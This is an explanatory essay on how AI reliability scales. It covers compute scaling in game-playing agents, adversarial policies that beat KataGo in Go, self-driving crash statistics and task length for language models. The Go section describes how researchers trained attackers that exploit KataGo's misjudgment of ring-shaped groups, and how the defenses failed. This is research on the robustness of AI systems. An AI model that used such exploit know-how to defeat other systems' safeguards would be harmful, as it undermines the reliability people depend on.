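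Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the same result for any system that makes independent attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. If ties are impossible, such a system gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the problem. The fitted slope for Hex is somewhat steeper, at 510 points per tenfold increase, so an agent with twice the compute should win 71% of the time instead of the 67% implied by a 400-point slope.

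The lottery is a useful yardstick because a system that learns from its earlier work ought to beat it. Liu and colleagues gave four AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as writing faster code for graphics chips. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate in the pooled results, so their users would have gained more by starting from scratch than by continuing a long session.

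Playing strength grows more slowly with compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. When the rating rises in a straight line, by $c$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, Bradley-Terry strength, whose logarithm gives the rating, grows as compute to the power $c/400$. That exponent is about 1.3 for Hex, while Neumann and Gros measured 0.55 for the other two games. They write that the reason for the difference is unclear. It could be the games or the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. Neumann and Gros also deliberately left most training settings untuned, and better settings might change the slope. Their results are therefore better evidence that the line is straight than of how steep it has to be.

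Neumann and Gros also measured the effect of network size alone, by training every network long enough that compute was not the limit. Strength grew as the number of parameters (adjustable values) to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so gaining 400 points required a network about 14 times as large. To check that this relationship did not arise only because AlphaZero agents were playing each other, they created opponents of different strengths by adding varying amounts of randomness to a perfect Connect Four program. Ratings based only on games involving these opponents gave almost the same exponent.

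Algorithms other than AlphaZero also produce straight lines of this kind. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents with A2C, a method that learns from rewards without searching ahead, on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get ratings without opponents, they ran every agent on the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The best ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted lines also predicted the results of training runs with up to a hundred times more compute, which average game scores did not predict reliably.

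| Game or process | Points per tenfold compute | Compute for 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 6 times |
| Independent attempts (theory) | 400 | 10 times |
| Starpilot | 241 | 46 times |
| Craftax | 224 | 61 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 times |
| Oware | 148 | about 500 times |

The last row comes from an appendix in which Neumann and Gros tested Oware, a game of capturing seeds from pits on a board. Its figure is the least certain in the table because the largest networks failed to train properly. The Craftax row leaves out an irregularity at small budgets, where the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue that no one should expect a scaling law in every environment.

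### Where the straight line may come from

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) looks for an explanation in how often each position occurs. Zipf's law is the observation that the $n$th most common word in a text appears roughly $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. Board games produce something similar because they branch. If every position has $b$ possible continuations and players choose at random, there are $b^t$ positions after $t$ moves, and each occurs in one game out of $b^t$. The $n$th most common position therefore occurs in roughly one game out of $n$. In games played by AlphaZero agents, frequency fell as $1/n^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0.

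A theory first proposed for language models connects this pattern to scaling. It assumes that a network learns separate pieces of a task, starting with the most common, and that each piece takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network ten times as large then learns ten times as many pieces, but the new ones help less because they are rarer. If the frequencies of the pieces follow a steep enough power law, the remaining error follows a power law too.

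Neumann and Gros tested the connection by changing how randomly agents chose moves, which changes how often each position occurs. The slope of rating against network size changed along with these frequencies, even over a range where the chance of choosing a best move stayed the same. AlphaZero networks were also most accurate on the most common positions, which is surprising because those positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search.

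The theory does not yet predict the slope. Its simplest form requires frequencies to fall faster than $1/n$, but in the training games they fell at that rate or more slowly. The theory also predicts a straight-line relation between the two slopes, but the relation was curved. A network's error on individual positions is only indirectly related to its chance of winning, and according to the paper, a full account is still missing.

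### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play did not cause the fall, since some Oware agents that Neumann and Gros trained with different settings reached higher ratings than the original curve's peak.

They attribute this to the rules of both games, in which players capture pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two opposing kings on a checkers board. These endings become some of the most common positions in the training data. In Oware, beyond roughly the 160 most common positions, more than 80% came from late in the game. Larger networks predicted the outcomes of these late positions better than smaller ones did, but were worse on openings. Accuracy matters more in openings, because a short search can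 solve an ending but not an opening.

The largest Oware network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the correct value of an opening position keeps changing as the agent improves, while the value of an ending hardly changes. The evidence is a correlation in two games, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. Removing all late positions from the training data does not fix the problem. In their earlier paper, they suspected that the cause was how the program presented the Oware board to the network, as whole numbers instead of zeros and ones. Whichever explanation is right, a curve can flatten or fall because training has gone wrong, even though better play is still possible.

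### Approaching the ceiling

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the frontier stays straight almost all the way to perfect play, so you can't tell from the slope that the ceiling is near. A Hex agent 400 points below perfect play would reach it with six times the compute, and another sixfold increase would add nothing. But before either increase, its record looks the same as that of an agent with 1,000 points still to gain, and extending the straight line would wrongly predict a gain from the second increase. Jones could predict where the line would end only by using results from smaller boards, where perfect play was within reach. This method requires a family of similar problems of increasing size, and a perfect player for at least some of them.

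All the games with a perfect or nearly perfect player to compare against are also small. Craftax is larger, but the best agent Zheng and colleagues trained scored only 54.0% on it, so their experiment shows the slope but not what happens near the maximum score.

An agent can have a nearly perfect rating without playing perfectly in every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing a best move from every legal position, and notes that an agent can win most of its games without doing so. The biggest of the Connect Four agents almost matched the perfect program in rating, but Neumann and Gros also tested agents on positions reached by random moves. There, large networks were hardly better than small ones at predicting who would win, and even the best networks' suggested moves were far from the perfect program's. Strong players rarely reach such positions,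 so these weaknesses barely lower an agent's rating until an opponent learns to steer the game toward those positions.

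## Go: programs with superhuman ratings that still lose

Researchers have trained opponents of this kind that beat some of the strongest Go programs in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go programs are rated hundreds of points above the best professionals. But a rating summarizes average results against a particular pool of opponents, and a program can lose almost every game to an opponent outside that pool.

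### Ratings from AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind (2017) published ratings for several Go programs on a scale tied to human players. Crazy Stone, an earlier program, was rated about 1,900. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European professional Fan Hui, was rated about 3,100, and the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 about 3,700. AlphaGo Master, which beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, reached about 4,800. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, reached 5,185. *Truth from Zero* (2017) places AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human player. At a gap of 1,500 points, Elo's formula predicts that the stronger player loses about one game in 5,600.

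No person has played enough games against AlphaGo Zero to check this. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. By the rule of three, that result alone shows a win rate above about 97%, or a lead of more than roughly 600 points. The larger gaps come from adding up results between programs.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its rating on a list of professionals whose top player had 3845 points. They assumed that ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, and then added the rating gaps between ELF and later programs. By this estimate, KataGo's best network of mid-2022 had about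 2738 points without search, the level of a weak professional. With a search of 512 visits per move, each of which normally examines one new position, it had about 4500.

Ratings estimated through long chains of comparisons like this can be far off. Wang and colleagues used the same method to rate a copy of AlphaZero and got results from 3174 to 3813, a range of more than one and a half increments, depending on which older program they started from.

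Extra search still adds many rating points when KataGo's networks play one another. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of visits raised ratings by a nearly constant amount. For one early network, they projected a gain of 834 points from 50 times the search. That is about 148 points per doubling, so a gain of 400 points would take about 6.5 times the search.

### How far programs are from perfect play

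Nobody knows how far these ratings are from perfect play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any program to solve the full board. Wu has estimated the fair compensation for moving second on boards of different sizes. Fair compensation equals the margin by which the first player would win if both sides played perfectly. Following his analysis, Wang and colleagues gave the second player 8.5 points on a seven-by-seven board and 6.5 on the full board. But even if we knew the exact margin, we couldn't tell from it how often a program makes mistakes.

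Go players also measure differences in strength by handicap stones, which the weaker player places before the game. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or AI. If that includes a perfect player, professionals are less than nine stones from perfect play, but this is a very loose upper limit.

Lost games provide more direct evidence. Go experts can often find the last position from which the losing program could still have won. In the games described below, ordinary amateurs would have found the winning move.

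### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues built their attacker from a small network that at first played at random. It trained in games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so training did not push it to imitate KataGo's style. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could get that network's output for any position but had no access to its internal values. Its first opponents were weak early versions of KataGo that played without search. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions and then to opponents that searched more.

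The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into ending the game early while behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost every game. Repeating the training against the protected program produced a different attacker, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to beat professionals. The second attacker also worked against KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule had not created the weakness.

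The second attacker exploits KataGo's misjudgment of groups of stones that form a ring. It places a small group and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually has several chances to escape, often by capturing the small group inside. But it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and it may detect the danger only one move before it loses the ring. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's author reports that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgment in many of these positions.

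More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment. In rating terms, the attacker's lead fell from 623 points to 164 over about eleven doublings of search. KataGo gained only about 41 points per doubling, and at that rate gaining 400 points would take about 900 times as much search. Because only 50 games were played at the highest setting, the true gain could be from about 30 to 50 points per doubling. If the trend continued, KataGo would need more than a year per move to win nine games out of ten.

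The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move every time. Against a less trained attacker, half a million visits had been enough to find a winning move in eight of ten positions. The fully trained attacker seems to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

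### Why no rating fits the attacker

The attacker is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. Amateurs beat the attacker, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo assumes that strength is transitive. Wang and colleagues put Lee Sedol 2,068 points above GNU Go, an old program that plays at about 10 or 11 kyu and so ranks well above the attacker. KataGo with 512 visits is about 650 points above the top professional. Together, these gaps put KataGo more than 2,700 points above the attacker, so the attacker should win less than one game in five million. Yet it wins 97% of its games against KataGo with eight times as much search. KataGo's published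 rating doesn't reflect this because the attacker is not in its usual pool of opponents.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server, a version of KataGo that the researchers had not set up. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

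### Three attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games to start from positions with these rings, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo could also beat new attackers, and then tried two other defenses.

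For their second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker to beat the improved KataGo. Their third defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make it hard to judge large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

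New attackers beat all three. The table gives each attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defense) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
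| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated the first attacker's share at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The last row is an exception to the pattern of attacks that need relatively little compute. The transformer program had only brief training, and adapting an existing attacker to it took almost three-quarters as much compute as training the program.

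Training KataGo against specific attacks largely protected it from those attacks, but not from a variation on one of them. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two new attackers to KataGo's training. One used rings. The other, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the May version, using less than 1% of the compute that had gone into training KataGo, and it won 75% of its games with a larger ring. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo also began releasing in May, which may be harder to beat.

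In the arms race, the nine rounds of learning to defend took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), while the nine rounds of finding new attacks took 5,114. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but it became weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with equal search, a lead of about 115 rating points. A separately trained attacker, using 5% as much compute, won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

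Failing to find an attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. Three of the nine attackers did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat, which could have meant the defense was working, but the ninth attacker later beat those defenders as well. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least compute anyone would need to train a successful attacker. Experiments can only set an upper limit on this number, because an attack that needs less compute may always remain undiscovered.

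The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional network is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is also a cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the strategies that expose its mistakes. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find attacks more efficiently. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method of searching for a system's failures without training an attacker.

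### When rare failures matter

People usually reply that these positions hardly ever arise in normal play, and there is good evidence for this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack.

KataGo is probably reliable enough for studying Go. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses its judgments as the correct answers for about 69,000 positions from games that players had submitted for review. If KataGo badly misjudged one position in 1,000, about 69 of those answers would be wrong, which would barely affect an average. KataGo is probably also reliable enough for *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), which uses it to measure how tense a position is, and for players who want a practice partner or a review of their games.

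Blind spots can also occur in ordinary play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, describes a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger that earlier Go programs were known to misplay. KataGo's developers corrected this with hand-made training positions. The transformer program was trained without such positions, and the weakness seems to have reappeared when a professional played the opening against it.

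The reply fails when opponents can choose the positions, as in a tournament or a game for money. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against those who know the attack. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the program loses about 0.2% of its games overall instead of 0.1%. If one in 100 knows it, the program loses about 1.1%, which is a full nine less reliable. If one in ten knows it, the program loses almost 10%.

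## Self-driving cars: what each further nine takes to reach and to prove

Rare situations arise on the road without an opponent choosing them, and a car that handles one badly can kill someone. Self-driving has therefore become the standard example of how hard the later nines are. Andrej Karpathy based his claim that every nine takes the same amount of work on his time leading self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. He made the claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, adding that a demo that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine".

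### Karpathy's claim and what others made of it

Karpathy was speaking from experience and gave no measurements. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo, then Google's self-driving project, took him on a drive around Palo Alto that he remembers as perfect. He thought a product was close. Later, in his five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines". That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. He didn't say which failures he was counting, or whether "work" meant money, staff or time. The estimate is too rough to show that the effort stayed constant. A team that gained its first nine in one year and its second in four would also have gained two nines in five years.

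Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The March of Nines*, calls the idea that each nine takes equal effort "workplace folklore" and adds that, according to some technologists, each nine can take ten times as much effort as the last. If each nine takes equal effort, going from two nines to five takes three times as much effort as the second nine did. If the effort grows tenfold each time, it takes 1,110 times as much.

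Kelly also concludes that full autonomy may take as much effort as everyone has spent to get to Waymo's current level. If each nine takes equal effort, that is true only if as many nines remain as engineers have already gained. Nikhil Mungel, in a guest post for VentureBeat, makes a weaker claim about AI agents, that each nine "often requires comparable engineering effort", but he gives no figures for effort either. Each nine does take the same effort in some mathematical models, where a system repeats a step and takes a vote, but a car gets only one attempt at each junction.

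### How reliable human drivers are

The number of nines depends on the unit and the kind of failure. Kelly counts by the mile. Human drivers cause an injury about once every million miles, which is six nines, and a death about once every 100 million miles, which is eight. Counting by ten-mile trips takes one nine off each figure, and counting by decisions, at 100 decisions a mile, adds two. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles California filings, lists 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025, or just over four nines per trip. A tenfold improvement adds one nine in any unit, so gains are easier to compare than totals.

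Human drivers show that eight nines per mile is attainable, at least for fatal crashes. Their average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver should do better. Nobody can calculate how much better, because crash records may show who was drunk, but there is no count of the miles people drive drunk or sober.

Some driving software is far below the human level. *TeraSim* (2025) reports a test of the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a traffic simulator. In about 6,000 simulated drives, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles, compared with once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. The gap is more than three nines, even though the simulator gave the software perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights.

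### Miles between disengagements

The longest public record of progress comes from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies to report each disengagement during testing, when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. The table's data for the first two years come from Waymo (2019), for 2020 from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and for 2025 from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The 2021 figure is calculated from the 292 disengagements Waymo reported that year.

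| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

The distance between disengagements grew 5.4 times from 2017 to 2020, a rate that would give a tenfold improvement in about four years. From 2017 to 2025, it grew only 3.4 times, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take about 15 years. The 2020 figure is based on only 21 disengagements, so chance alone could have put it anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. Waymo attributed the drop in 2021 to a new vehicle.

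Neither estimate deserves much trust. Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of Waymo's rival Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise's own figure had risen 134% in 2019. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) says that teams differ in what they report. A company can also move its tests to harder streets as its software improves, which keeps the figure flat.

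California's DMV says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that it did not design disengagement reports for comparing companies. The reports also leave out driving under commercial deployment permits. In 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo, but that figure is based on only 20 disengagements. The department has proposed replacing the measure with reports of hard braking, stuck vehicles, system failures and total mileage.

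### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are a better measure because they are the failures people care about. Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the company's crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, whether or not Waymo was at fault.

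| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

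An 82% reduction means 5.6 times fewer crashes, or about three-quarters of a nine better than human drivers. With 182 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is fairly narrow, from a reduction of about 79% to one of 85%. Crashes causing serious injury or death fell by 95%, from 58 expected to about three. A count of three is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, a range wider than a whole nine.

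The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. It doesn't adjust for unreported crashes when comparing serious injuries or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage. The benchmark also affects comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, but its own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human rates were 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and they account for most of the difference between the two cities' results.

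Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, or nearly half, and in some of them another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo. Even if Waymo eliminated every other type of crash, these 88 would leave it only about 12 times safer than human drivers, or slightly more than one nine. Other drivers may therefore set a task ceiling on this measure, at least while people drive most of the cars around Waymo's.

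Insurance claims more closely reflect what Waymo controls, because they cover damage for which someone holds its cars liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

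The best independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. The resulting counts, according to Collision Repair Mag, were 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 human crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, which is half a nine. Its rate of crashes involving injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

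The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two gaps in the comparison. Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that empty seats do not stop airbags from going off, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

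No comparable figures exist for Tesla's robotaxis. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only one to publish its driverless mileage. Without Tesla's mileage, researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from its crash reports. Tesla's driver-assistance system covers far more miles, but a person sits behind the wheel and can take over, so its safety record partly reflects what the driver does. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes each group has, which does not require mileage. This method can include every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often their cars crash.

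### Years and money per nine

Waymo's crash record begins too late to show a full nine of improvement. By late 2023, after 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The reduction was 73% in mid-2024, at about 22 million miles, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer than humans*. It was 82% in December 2025, and remained there in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and in June. These figures show no sign of a tenfold gain in two and a half years, although the software may have improved more than they suggest, because the benchmark methods changed and Waymo moved into new areas.

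eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reported an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes at 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 the reduction was 95%. Waymo's rate of these crashes therefore fell from about 15% of the human rate to about 5%, a gain of half a nine in roughly a year and a half. Much of that gain could be luck, because there were so few crashes.

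Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and its cars now have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, or slightly more than six nines per mile. Over 17 years, that averages a little under three years per nine. This average is less useful than a figure for a shorter period because it would be the same even if the last nine had taken ten years.

How much money each nine took is also unclear. Kelly puts Waymo's total spending at about $25 billion, which would average around $4 billion per nine if reliability is measured by the mile, and more if it is measured by the trip, because that measure gives fewer nines. He does not break the total down by year. Calculating the cost of each nine would require Waymo's spending and staff numbers for each period, and a failure rate measured the same way throughout. Neither is public, so Karpathy's claim remains a plausible recollection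 that outsiders cannot check.

### What it takes to prove safety

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the cost of proof in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. In early 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table shows how long a fleet would need at that pace.

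| Claim about the death rate | Miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than human drivers' | 275 million | 16 months |
| Ten times lower | 2.75 billion | 13 years |
| A hundred times lower | 27.5 billion | 132 years |

Measuring a death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Estimating a human-level rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths.

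Waymo's mileage through June was within a week's driving of 275 million, but the rule requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries. If one of the roughly three crashes in that category was fatal, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if all three were, to about 710 million. These distances are also based on a national average that includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has done little driving, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with such an average. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

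A growing fleet can gather evidence faster. Waymo's total mileage rose about twelvefold between June 2024 and June 2026. If that growth continued, total mileage would increase tenfold about every 22 months, so proving each further nine would take about 22 months too. Each nine would still require ten times as much driving as the last, and ten times as many cars would be on the road before it was proven.

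Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, a fleet could show that it was no worse than human drivers after 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or 800,000 miles without any injury crash. Using these results to predict deaths requires assuming that minor and fatal crashes fall in proportion. Waymo's record suggests that they may not, since about 6% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers are serious, compared with fewer than 2% of Waymo's. This difference favors Waymo so far, but a driverless car could also have a rare kind of failure that causes few minor crashes and is often fatal.

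Simulation can test deadly situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes people have, but it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

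### Why later nines may be different

The most direct reason is that rare situations take a long time to find. At 4 million miles a week, a situation that occurs once every million miles comes up four times a week, so engineers soon have plenty of examples. One that occurs once every 100 million miles comes up about twice a year. As with Butler and Finelli's software bugs, the wait for each new example grows longer even if the repairs get no harder. Kelly makes a similar point about reliability beyond five nines, where engineers are "designing for things that have never happened".

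New places can also bring back problems that engineers had solved elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of the five cities on the safety hub gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon remove the safety driver in Denver, which has snowy winters, and in Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It also plans to enter London, Munich and Singapore. It is not yet known whether its crash rate will carry over to such places, and insurers will have to price that risk.

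Each new city also starts with very little evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, so its hub shows a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have had none about 15% of the time. The IIHS result for Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, is based on about 555,000 miles, over which drivers with the study's average human rate would have about two crashes.

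Remote help makes it hard to tell how many nines of reliability the car would achieve on its own. When a Waymo meets something it can't interpret, it can contact a person for more information. Karpathy argues that companies have moved the human driver out of sight without removing the need for one, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Kelly thinks the cars would probably be less safe than human drivers without this help, but concedes nobody knows. The combined record is what matters to passengers, but it is a misleading measure of the software's progress, because a car that stops and asks for help replaces a possible crash with a delay and a staffing cost. Counting stuck vehicles, as California proposes, would add some of these hidden failures to the record.

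Finally, the system keeps changing. Waymo combines results from all its software and hardware versions, because dividing them up would leave too few crashes for statistical comparisons. The combined results are a good measure of the whole program's effect on road safety, but they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today. The drop in miles per disengagement in 2021 shows how much a new vehicle can matter, and Waymo is now introducing two. Its filing with California regulators adds the electric Waymo Ojai to the driverless fleet, and the company has begun testing a Hyundai with a safety specialist on board. Strictly, a claim about deaths for any one version would require 275 million miles on that version alone. At the pace of early 2026, that would take 16 months, during which Waymo could not change its software, even to make repairs that might prevent a crash.

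## Running sums: how step accuracy sets the length of task a model can finish

A further nine means fewer crashes over the same distance for a self-driving car. It also lets an AI model that works through a task step by step finish longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who overlooks this will underestimate progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Improving a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a short test, but can let it finish ten times as many steps on a long task.

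### From step accuracy to task length

Recall that if steps fail independently, a model with step accuracy $p$ completes all $H$ steps of a task with probability $p^H$. To find how many steps it can finish with a success rate of $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides, which gives $H\ln p = \ln s$, or

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps finished with 50% success | With 80% success | With 99% success |
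|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 22,314 | 1,005 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the task length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step. Halving the failure rate doubles the length, and adding a nine to the step accuracy multiplies it by ten. The length also depends heavily on the success rate required. A model with 99.99% step accuracy can finish a 6,931-step task half the time, but only 100 steps if it must succeed 99 times in 100.

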